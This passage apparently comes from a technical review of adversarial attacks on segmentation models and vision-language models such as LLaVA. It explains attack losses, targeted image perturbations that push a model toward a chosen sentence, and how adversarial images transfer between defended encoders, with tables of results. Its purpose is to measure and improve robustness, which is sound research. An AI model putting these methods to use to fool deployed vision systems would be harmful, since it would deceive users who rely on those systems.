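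Most of the gain comes from replacing plain cross-entropy, which was up to 22 points weaker than the Tsallis loss. Compared with the best of the other four losses in each setting, the Tsallis loss was at most 0.8 points stronger and up to 1.4 points weaker. Its advantage is consistency, as its average rank for accuracy among the six attacks was 1.38, against 2.43 for masked cross-entropy, the next best. Masked cross-entropy works very well at large budgets, but at 4/255 it was the weakest of the five replacements on all three robust networks, and on the PASCAL VOC network it was also slightly weaker than plain cross-entropy. At that budget, though, all six losses were within two points of each other on each network.

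A single run is still not a reliable evaluation. On the VOC network at 12/255, combining several attacks with different fixed values of q lowered accuracy to 27.2%, 3.5 points below the single run. The optimiser also affects the result. CosPGD left what appears to be the same network with 56.6% accuracy in the earlier tests by Croce and colleagues, but 34.6% with the shared optimiser.

The Tsallis schedule starts with fairly confident pixels and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. The attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes in the other direction. It starts with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises this threshold at every step, to 0.91 after one step and above 0.99 after four. In their tests, attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had minimal effect, as expected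 from the factor 1 − p_y. Flipping the uncertain pixels first is meant to remove context that the model uses to label their neighbours. On PASCAL VOC, the attack reduced mIoU to below 3% within 10 steps. Neither paper compares the two attacks, so it is not clear which order is better.

A loss that works well for attacking segmentation models may not work well for training them. Croce and colleagues found no improvement over cross-entropy when they used their attack losses in adversarial training. A loss that ignores confidently wrong pixels provides no gradient for correcting them.

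### The cross-entropy of an answer

Models such as LLaVA answer questions about images. A vision encoder, usually one called CLIP, turns the image into a list of vectors, and a language model reads these along with the question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a correct answer y_1, ..., y_T to question s about image x, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1, ..., y_{t−1}, x, s)

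Each term is a cross-entropy whose classes are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. At each position, the attacker gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer instead of the model's own output. An untargeted attack changes the image to raise L, while a targeted attack replaces y with a chosen sentence and changes the image to lower L. Text tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so with text inputs the attacker can only use gradients to rank discrete changes, such as swapping one token for another.

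Suppose the answer is "a red bus", with one token per word, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The loss is 0.38. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "red" to 0.05, the loss rises to 3.15, and the model may write "a blue bus". The third term still measures how likely "bus" is after "a red", even though the model no longer writes "red". The loss can also rise without an error if the model gives the same answer in different words.

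The choice of reference answer has a large effect on measured robustness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with different vision encoders, using 500 images from each of six datasets. Their simpler attack ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD in 16-bit arithmetic against one correct answer. The stronger one used several correct answers, then attacked the surviving images again in 32-bit arithmetic. The table shows results at 8/255. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

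| Vision encoder | Captions: clean | One answer | Stronger attack | Questions: clean | One answer | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial training in LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

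FARE is a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned to resist perturbations while keeping its outputs close to the original's. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on a very large set of web images and captions. With FARE, the model's captions look three times as good under the simpler attack as under the stronger one. The experiment changes both the reference answers and the numerical precision, so it does not show which matters more. The simpler attack must also have failed to find some perturbations that cause wrong answers, because on questions about text in images the CLIP model's accuracy was higher at 8/255 (6.52%) than at 4/255 (6.20%).

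Adversarial training helped only when the encoder was already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced performance to zero.

Other measurements also show that undefended models fail at these budgets and that the fine-tuned encoders differ by less. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with the original CLIP almost completely fails at 8/255. The paper's own encoder beat FARE by only 1.8 CIDEr points on captions and 1.4 percentage points on questions. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's open model Llama 3.2 Vision in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. Llama was less accurate on unmodified images but lost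 less accuracy under attack.

### Shared weaknesses among defended models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether an image that fools one defended model also fools others with similar defences. They used the answer loss above, kept the question fixed, and changed the image by up to 4/255 over 100 steps of PGD. Their four systems all used LLaVA-1.5-7B as the language model and differed only in the vision encoder. They counted only questions that all four had answered correctly before the attack. Each row gives the encoder used to make the adversarial images, each column gives the encoder tested, and each figure is the share of answers that became wrong.

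| Images made on | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Adversarial images made on FARE fooled the SimCLIP system almost as often as images made on SimCLIP. Both encoders are designed to stay close to CLIP's original outputs, which may be why they share more errors with each other than with TeCoA. Images made on the undefended CLIP hardly affected the defended systems. Keeping a robust encoder private therefore gives little protection if a similar one is public.

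The absolute rates are probably too low. Malik and colleagues tested the same language model on the same question set, VQAv2, at the same budget, and accuracy with CLIP fell from 75.5% to 28.4%. That is a loss of about 62% of correct answers, compared with 35%. The rates may be low because the test used only questions that all four systems answered correctly before the attack, which favours easy questions, and because the attack used a single reference answer.

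Wang and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred less well among four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. PGD images made to attack one classifier, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, fooled the other three 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded on 14% to 42% of images. An attack designed for transfer did about as well, at 5.9%.

Sharing was strongest among purifiers, which try to clean an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. Ordinary PGD on the classifier fooled eight purified systems on an average of 16% of images. When the attack also differentiated through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model that stood in for the others, the average rose to 79%. All eight systems used the same undefended classifier, and the same images fooled it 88% of the time without a purifier. This is strong evidence that these purifiers fail to remove such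 perturbations, but weaker evidence that they share a flaw.
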